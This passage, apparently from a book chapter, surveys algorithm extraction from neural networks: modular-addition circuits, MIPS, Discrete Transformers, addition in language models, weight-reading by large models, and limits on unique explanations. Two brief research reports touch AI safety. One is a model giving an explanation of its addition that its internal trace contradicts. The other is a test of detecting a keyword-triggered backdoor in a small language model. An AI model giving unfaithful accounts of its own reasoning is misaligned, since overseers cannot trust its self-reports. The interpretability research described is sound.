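Yang and colleagues identified the attention heads that let Llama complete an ABA pattern, but a list of heads is not a program that can run on its own. Algorithm extraction goes further by producing a readable program that does the same computation as all or part of a trained network. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the researcher Chris Olah compares this kind of work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

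Regular geometry makes it plausible that an algorithm can be recovered from a small network. If a network places the numbers 0 to 11 evenly around a circle, one formula may describe how it adds them, whereas if it stored them as twelve unrelated vectors, the best description might be a table of 144 answers.

Some researchers want the recovered algorithm as code so that a computer can check it. Testing a network shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried, but a proof about a program can cover every possible input. People could then use the program instead of the network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) hope that automatic extraction will eventually help to build provably safe AI systems, and they cite Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) for this goal. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which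 is easy to write for addition but which nobody has for "give a helpful answer".

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is the same position as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

A network can store each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. This makes 7 about (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 about (−0.5, −0.87). To add the angles $x$ and $y$, the network can use two formulas from trigonometry:

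$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

For 7 and 8, the cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, so the answer is 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned this method. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so the input didn't show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. After training, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at a few frequencies. At frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next is a turn of

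$$w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The later parts of the network used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k$ = 14, for example, one step is a turn of about 45°. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the cosines and sines of $a$ and $b$, and the network's score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate that answer from some of the others. With $k$ = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

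The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. To test whether the network depends on these waves, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of it and measured its loss, which falls as the network gives the right answers higher probability. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
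| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward layer that carry their cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also greatly increased the loss. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses the waves, and the lower losses suggest that most of what the formula leaves out is noise.

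The network first memorised the training answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the wave method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs improved. Training continually shrank the weights, which favoured the wave method because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this shrinking or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

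The network uses an operation that works for any pair of numbers, as one would expect from the structured-vector view, but it contains no statement such as "add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary". The four products in the trigonometric formulas are the entries of the tensor product of the two points. However, addition gives the same result in either order, so the network doesn't have to bind the numbers to different roles.

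*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures, also learned waves and combined them with these formulas.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformer designs to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other gave every position the same attention weight, so it couldn't use attention to multiply coordinates, and it used an algorithm they call the Pizza instead.

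The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), which is at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, the position of 3. 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their average is at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling 45° also gives 90°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and the areas around such lines look like slices of pizza.

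To double the angle, a network can use the approximation

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t.$$

A feed-forward layer whose units replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values. One unit can output $x$ when $x$ is positive, another can output $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and their sum is $|x|$.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The score for an answer reflects this weakness:

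$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The first factor is zero for opposite numbers and small for numbers that are nearly opposite. The Clock's score doesn't have this factor.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one of the circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got only 33% of the sums right, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91% right, because pairs nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. With the same number of circles, the network with ordinary attention got every sum right.

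They also trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came at a higher share in wider networks. Two networks can therefore score perfectly on the same task using different algorithms.

Many networks used neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues didn't explain why other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but from these figures it seems to depend on the type of network and on how strictly one measures it.

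Clock and Pizza may still be versions of a single, more general algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For instance, to add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, we can split 12 into 3 × 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so the answer is 3.

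The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so a network can't split these problems exactly into smaller ones. McCracken and colleagues argue that each unit instead responds when the answer belongs to a set of numbers close together on one circle. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, so only the right answer fits well on all of them. Assuming that every unit follows a single wave, they proved that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained, with one to four layers, followed this pattern.

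This account is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues. The Clock and Pizza algorithms calculate differently on each circle but combine the circles in much the same way. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of detail to say which algorithm a network uses.

### Shuffles and multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Shuffles of three cards also form a group, but the order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

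*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the earlier analysis to such groups. It proposed that the network represents each operation as a matrix and combines two operations by multiplying their matrices. McCracken and colleagues describe this proposal as a generalisation of adding angles. A turn around a circle can also be written as a matrix, so the proposal would cover both addition and shuffles.

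McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sets of related operations called cosets. For example, the six shuffles of three cards fall into three sets according to which card ends up first. If one part of a network identifies the first card and another identifies the last, the whole order is determined. McCracken and colleagues consider the matrix account refuted as a universal explanation, and see the cosets as exact versions of the sets of neighbouring numbers in their own account.

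Finding the expected patterns in a network's weights may not settle a dispute over which algorithm it uses, since the same weights can fit more than one description. Researchers could use each description to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A description that omits an important part of the mechanism would give a minimum far below the network's actual accuracy.

An algorithm can also look more complicated than it is when researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they need only a few once the numbers are in the right order. Modulo 7, for instance, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves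 a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Placing the numbers around a circle in this order turns multiplication into adding angles. The Othello probes failed for a similar reason when researchers looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours".

### Automatic extraction with MIPS

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one small network. Michaud and colleagues tried to automate the whole process with a system called MIPS, which turns trained recurrent networks into Python programs. Like Elman's network, these read a sequence one item at a time and keep what they need in a state. MIPS works as follows:

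1. It searches for a very small network that solves the task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. It simplifies the state. One can change the coordinates of the state without affecting any output, provided that the rest of the network changes to match. MIPS chooses coordinates in which many weights become zero or whole numbers, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It translates the states into integers or bits. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the states form four clusters, they may represent two bits. MIPS then tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
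4. It makes a table of how each state and input lead to the next state and the output, searches for simple formulas that reproduce the table, and inserts them into a Python loop.

In the network for adding binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry digit. Given the next two digits, $c$ and $d$, and the carry $b$, the program outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two of them are. Nobody had given this method, known as a ripple-carry adder, to the network or to MIPS.

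Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for proving facts about programs, to show that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is a small example of checkable code, although they wrote the proof by hand. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still go wrong on longer numbers if small errors in its state built up.

The simplification step can determine whether people understand the program MIPS produces. When the task was to add the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, MIPS produced an equivalent program that kept the last five numbers and added them.

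MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write programs for the same tasks in early 2024, and it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. These results are weak evidence of which is better, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only a short example of each task and had three attempts, while the networks trained on millions of examples. The 62 tasks include only those that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS recovered programs from about half of the successful networks.

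Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the states were almost discrete, but noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it, though people could still see the right one. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the network used a continuous quantity, so there was no finite set of states to tabulate. MIPS extracted a program for adding modulo 3, but not for the very similar tasks of adding modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

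### A transformer designed for extraction

This method is harder to apply to an ordinary transformer, partly because superposition mixes the variables that a formula would need as separate inputs. One solution, used in *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), is to train a transformer so constrained that its weights translate directly into a program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such programs usually work with a limited set of categories, and presents a network that handles ordinary numbers, the Discrete Transformer.

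In the Discrete Transformer, the running vector is a list of separate variables, each a single number. Every component appends its result to the list, whereas an ordinary transformer would add it to the existing numbers. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks do the arithmetic, usually on two variables at a time.

Each component has to learn which variables to use. Training can't easily improve an all-or-nothing choice, so the component begins with a mixture and gradually commits to one variable. In a simplified version, the weight of variable $i$ with score $s_i$ is

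$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature $\tau$ of 10, the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. At a temperature of 0.1, the first variable has a weight of more than 0.9999. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training, a process called annealing. The networks usually learned to give good answers before all their choices had become definite.

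Zhang and colleagues test two hypotheses about what an attention head does. The head may always copy from a fixed distance, such as one position back, or it may copy the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. They check which hypothesis matches where the head attends on test sequences. Some heads match neither, but in these tasks those heads have little or no effect on the output.

For the arithmetic, they record the inputs and outputs of each small network and use symbolic regression, which searches many formulas for a simple one that fits. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula, until only the original inputs remain.

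One task was to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. An attention head copied the previous bit, a feed-forward network multiplied shifted versions of the two bits, and the output combined the results. After simplification, the program was

$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}.$$

This rule gives 1 for the bits 1 and 0, and 0 for 1 and 1. It is correct for any pair of bits, though few programmers would write it this way.

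Zhang and colleagues compared the extracted programs with those from MIPS:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | MIPS: perfect accuracy | Discrete Transformer: perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, such as sums | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Other tasks with whole numbers, such as logical operations | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object | 5 | Not applicable | Not applicable, but typical errors were below 0.01 |

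The similar scores make both systems look more reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. MIPS solved 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks in the comparison, but only about half of its original 62 tasks.

Some tasks also differed between the two systems. To compute a running total, the recurrent networks behind MIPS had to store the total in their state. The Discrete Transformer's input included its earlier answers, so it only had to add the next number to the last total. The MIPS program for binary addition was exact, while the Discrete Transformer's was 99% accurate and so can't be proved to always add correctly.

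The Discrete Transformer is better suited to asking for a particular kind of algorithm. It normally found the larger of two numbers with arithmetic, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned

$$y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the position and $x_t$ is the input. When they hid the two latest positions, it learned $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the first formula for $y_{t-1}$ into itself gives the second, so both describe the same motion.

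These benefits come with drawbacks. A small Discrete Transformer couldn't combine three bits when each feed-forward network could use only two variables, but it succeeded when each could use three. Tasks that combine information from a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Larger networks also produced longer programs, with several heads doing the same job. One program for adding two numbers was 78 lines long, and Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 22 by penalising unnecessary outputs during training.

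### What discreteness contributes

Researchers have had the most success extracting algorithms from networks when they chose tasks with short exact solutions and either used very small networks or forced a network to make discrete choices. The results show that training can produce the equivalent of a symbolic program, but they are much weaker evidence that networks trained on ordinary text or images contain one.

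A classical theorist could point out that the Discrete Transformer meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements, since each variable has its own place and the operations respond to what that place contains. But Zhang and colleagues built those places into the network, much as one could make Marcus's network copy every digit by giving all the digits the same connections.

The recurrent networks are better evidence for the classical view, because nobody required their states to form clusters or grids. But some solved their tasks perfectly with continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't translate. A network can therefore give exact answers without using discrete symbols internally.

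Modular addition shows that an algorithm can be readable without being discrete. People can follow each step of the Clock, although it works with angles and weighted sums. Discreteness adds exactness, which makes a complete proof possible for a program that uses only whole numbers. Nanda and colleagues' formula leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and a proof about the formula wouldn't automatically apply to the network.

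A program extracted to explain a network, not just replace it, should also reproduce the network's mistakes. A program that gives only right answers might reach them by a different method. The Pizza formula passed this test: when Zhong and colleagues left the network with a single circle, the formula predicted which pairs of numbers the network would get wrong.

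## Recovering algorithms from language models

The small networks that add modulo 59 or 113 learned only that task. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses some of the same weights for grammar, geography and spelling. Addition is a good first task for finding algorithms in a language model because nobody gave the model a method for it and each problem has a known right answer.

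### Two accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters as they added numbers below 100. They found that the activations for the numbers lie close to a helix, a curve that rises as it goes round. The number $a$ has the coordinates

$$\Big(a,\;\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\;\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big),$$

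with a separate cosine and sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first coordinate represents the size of the number. On the circle with period 10, 36 has the same position as 46 and 56, so that circle represents the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining angles, as the Clock algorithm does. On the circle with period 10, for example, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95.

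To test whether the model uses a helix to represent numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the activations. Then, while the model was adding, they replaced its activations for one number with the fitted point for another. The model's answer moved towards the sum with the new number, so the helix contains information that the model uses. They recovered the format of the numbers and the general method, but couldn't work out exactly how the feed-forward layers turn the points for two numbers into the point for their sum.

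In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a larger set of features that people can label more easily, then mapped which features influenced which others on that prompt. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, using features such as "near 36" and "near 60". The other used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which fixed the last digit as 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

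When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the trace contained no such steps. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and separately learned to add by predicting answers. A model's explanation is therefore a poor way to find out which algorithm it uses. The program that MIPS extracted from the small recurrent network for binary addition showed that the network did carry digits, so networks can learn the schoolbook method when they receive the digits in order.

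Both accounts separate the size of a number from its last digit, but they come from different models and methods, so they may not describe the same algorithm. The Anthropic method explains one prompt at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Programs that imitate attention heads

An attention head computes how much weight to give each word available to it and what information to pass on from that word. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that compute only the weights.

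Researchers ran four language models on simple stories and recorded each attention head's weights. They then showed the strongest weights to another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write a function that takes only the sentence and returns the head's table of weights. After seeing where the function did best and worst, the model could revise it once. The process cost about $150 and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models.

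To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared its table $\hat A$ with the head's real table $A$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a head gives three words the weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the program gives them 1, 0 and 0. Adding the smaller weight for each word gives 0.8, and adding the larger weight for each gives 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67.

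For each head, they then chose the best program from the whole library. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, which uses later words as well as earlier ones, was much harder to imitate.

For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fit better than the one written for that head. One reason may be that many heads do much the same simple thing. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first word of the text, so one short program fits them all fairly well. A high average fit can therefore hide how little the programs explain about the more unusual heads.

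Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' attention weights with the programs, starting with the best matches. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads.

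The wrong programs are a weak control, because a head that attends to the wrong tokens can feed misleading information to the rest of the model. Hayes and colleagues therefore also deleted the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion always raised perplexity more than the programs did. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. On multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced, but in GPT-2, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the heads they replaced first contributed almost nothing. The better evidence for the programs comes from the heads they replaced later, where deletion did more damage.

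Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only which words a head attends to. What the head passes on still depends on the model's matrices, which nobody has translated. For example, Yang and colleagues found symbol abstraction heads in Llama that pass on a word's position instead of the word itself. A short program could reproduce which words these heads attend to, but not what they pass on.

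### Training a model to be readable

A different approach is to train a language model so that its algorithms are easier to find. In ordinary transformers, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

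They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a particular task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model did this in a few steps:

1. An early feed-forward layer produces one signal for "this is a quotation mark" and another for whether it is single or double.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the words in between.
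3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the text, and the model predicts the matching mark.

The model could still do the task after Gao and colleagues removed everything except these few parts, and it failed when they removed the parts themselves. Here, unlike in the programs for attention heads, people can read both where the head attends and what it copies. The model stores the type of quotation mark in its own place, and a separate process acts on it, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn required of symbols. But the type has only two possible values, so representing it is a much smaller achievement than representing a variable that any word can fill.

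Making the model readable greatly reduced its capability. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* reports Gao's estimate that the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly. Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models balanced capability and readability better, but they were still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

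These sparse models show that a transformer can predict text with algorithms that people can follow. They are weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which are not trained to keep their computations separate. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training layers that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, but their results were preliminary.

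### Reading a network from its weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could identify what small networks do from their weights alone. They gave Astra each network's weights as rows of numbers and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra identified all four games correctly, without running the networks or seeing a list of possible answers.

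In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test three times with the same four networks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, were each right 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

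However, that arrangement reveals a lot about the game. Each network receives the game as a 10 × 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If a square never contains the player, the player input for that square is always zero, and training never changes the weights leading from it. The same effect stopped Marcus's network from learning about the last digit. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore map where things appeared during training, and plotting them shows the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

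Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than the map by training networks on three games that were not in the original study. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra named the game in all three attempts and found the nine holes, but it wrongly concluded that the player caught moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra described the layout well but never identified that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger each time. It recovered where things were but mostly missed the rules that connect actions to results, which an algorithm would have to include.

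Networks are harder to interpret without a map of what their inputs represent. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. It named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. When it correctly identified Pong and Breakout, it found the important bytes by reading the weights, then relied largely on remembering which byte stores the position of the ball or the paddle.

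Familiar examples can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used a network trained to sort pictures from CIFAR-10, a common set of test images, into ten classes. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly found that the output weights separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which doesn't affect how the network works. Claude still found the group of four in its new position, but it named the classes in the usual order, mistaking automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, Claude interpreted the output for trees as "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, but changing the order is a good control because it helps show whether an interpretation comes from the weights or from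 the model's expectations.

Claude did better when it could compare a network with a known mechanism. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three small text-predicting transformers and let it use Python to analyse the weights, but not to run the networks. In all 15 attempts, Claude multiplied the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to and what it passes on, and found the head that copies repeated text, although it sometimes named extra heads. It also said every time that the network was trained on English, but one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters.

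The most complete translation was of a Breakout-playing network that had never been trained. Astra wrote its weights directly, and only 815 of the 20,486 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into Python without running it. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there.

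This is full algorithm extraction, but the network contained a short program to find because Astra had built it by turning a plan into switches. The networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a hidden flaw. They trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular keyword, and gave Astra the weights of that model and of a clean one. Astra picked out the faulty model in all 10 attempts when the bad examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they appeared only at the end. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do.

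### When several algorithms fit

Even if a program gives the same answers as a network and passes tests that change the network's activations, another program may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation.

Take a network that receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two intermediate units. The first is on only when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and the second is on only when $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0. The output is on if either unit is on. Reading "on" as "true" gives this program:

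- Check whether $a$ is 1 alone, and whether $b$ is 1 alone.
- Answer yes if either is true.

But we can also read "off" as "true" for the two intermediate units. The first unit is off whenever $a$ being 1 guarantees that $b$ is 1 too, and the second is off whenever the reverse holds. The program becomes:

- Check whether $a$ implies $b$, and whether $b$ implies $a$.
- Answer yes unless both are true.

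No experiment on the network can favour one program over the other. For example, if a researcher forces the first unit on, both programs predict that the output will be on. One could reply that the programs are the same algorithm in different words, since both do the same work in the same order.

Méloux and colleagues found that in networks trained on simple logical tasks, different sets of units and connections could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour without the rest. A single set could have several logical interpretations, and quite different algorithms could match the same network under the usual tests. One algorithm could also match several parts of the network. A researcher who stopped at the first good explanation would not know whether others existed.

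Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter standards, or accept that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets them predict and change what the network does. The second option works for many practical purposes, but it is less helpful in deciding between the classical and connectionist views, which disagree about whether a network really contains a rule. To settle that, researchers would have to show that every explanation that fits the network contains a rule.

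### When almost any algorithm fits

A more serious problem lies in how activations are linked to a program's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm for a task can be made to fit almost any network if this link can be arbitrarily complex.

The same two-bit task shows how. Suppose someone claims that a network first computes $V$, whether both bits are 1, and $W$, whether at least one is, and then answers 1 if $W$ is true and $V$ is not. Nobody has looked at how the network really works. All we know is that each input produces a different activation at some layer:

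| Input | Activation | V | W | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | $h_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because the activations differ, this table can serve as the link between the network and the program. It gives the right values of $V$ and $W$ for every input. It also works for interventions. To change $V$ to 1 while the network processes the input 1, 0, a researcher looks up the activation for $V$ = 1 and $W$ = 1, which is $h_4$, and replaces the network's current activation with it. The network then outputs 0, as the program does when $V$ is changed to 1.

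The combination $V$ = 1 and $W$ = 0 never occurs, and the program predicts 0 for it, so the researcher can assign it any unused activation that makes the network output 0. The claim now passes every test, but the table performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A rival claim, that the layer only stores the two bits and later layers do all the computation, would pass the same tests.

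Checking the link on new inputs helps only partly. A lookup table has no entry for an input it hasn't seen, but a flexible enough link can learn to compute $V$ from whatever traces of the input remain in the activation, and it will then succeed on new inputs too. Complicated probes carry the same danger, but it is worse here because even interventions don't expose the problem.

Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible link between the algorithm's variables and the models' activations, the models matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the interventions. The link determined which activation was written into the model, so it could supply one that made even a random network produce the right name.

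Requiring the link to be linear removes most of this freedom. Each variable must then correspond to a direction or a small set of directions, and changing the variable means moving the activation along them. Suppose the four activations in the table are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each bit has its own direction, but $V$ has none, because any weighted sum that gives 0 for the first three activations must also give 0 for the fourth, where $V$ is 1. The claim about $V$ and $W$ therefore fails the linear test, while the claim that the layer stores the two bits passes.

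The claim that just failed this test would pass it in a network whose activations were the values of $V$ and $W$ themselves. The result depends on how the network arranges its activations, as it should. The test is also harder to pass by luck in a real model, because a direction in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 numbers to adjust, while there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 to add.

However, extraction now depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stores a variable in concentric layers, as some small recurrent networks store position, a linear test will reject the algorithm the network uses. Allowing slightly more complicated links would fix that case, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled limit on how complicated the links can get. Researchers can at least choose the type of link before the experiment and try it on an untrained copy of the network.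 If the algorithm fits the untrained copy just as well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence of what the network has learned.

### Is there a short description to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt anyone will translate a large model into terms people can understand. They argue that complex systems such as weather and brains rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that a description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what a huge model does. They also point to years of research with few practical results. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activations first and examine the details only where that helps.

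A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm a language model has learned may have no short description. Llama-3B is small by current standards, but its three billion weights, at two bytes each, take up six billion bytes, as much as 6,000 long books. Some of that is surely redundant, but much of it stores facts, such as which company has which CEO, that no program can work out from anything shorter. If Hinton was right that networks combine many small inferences, the methods for using those facts may not be short either.

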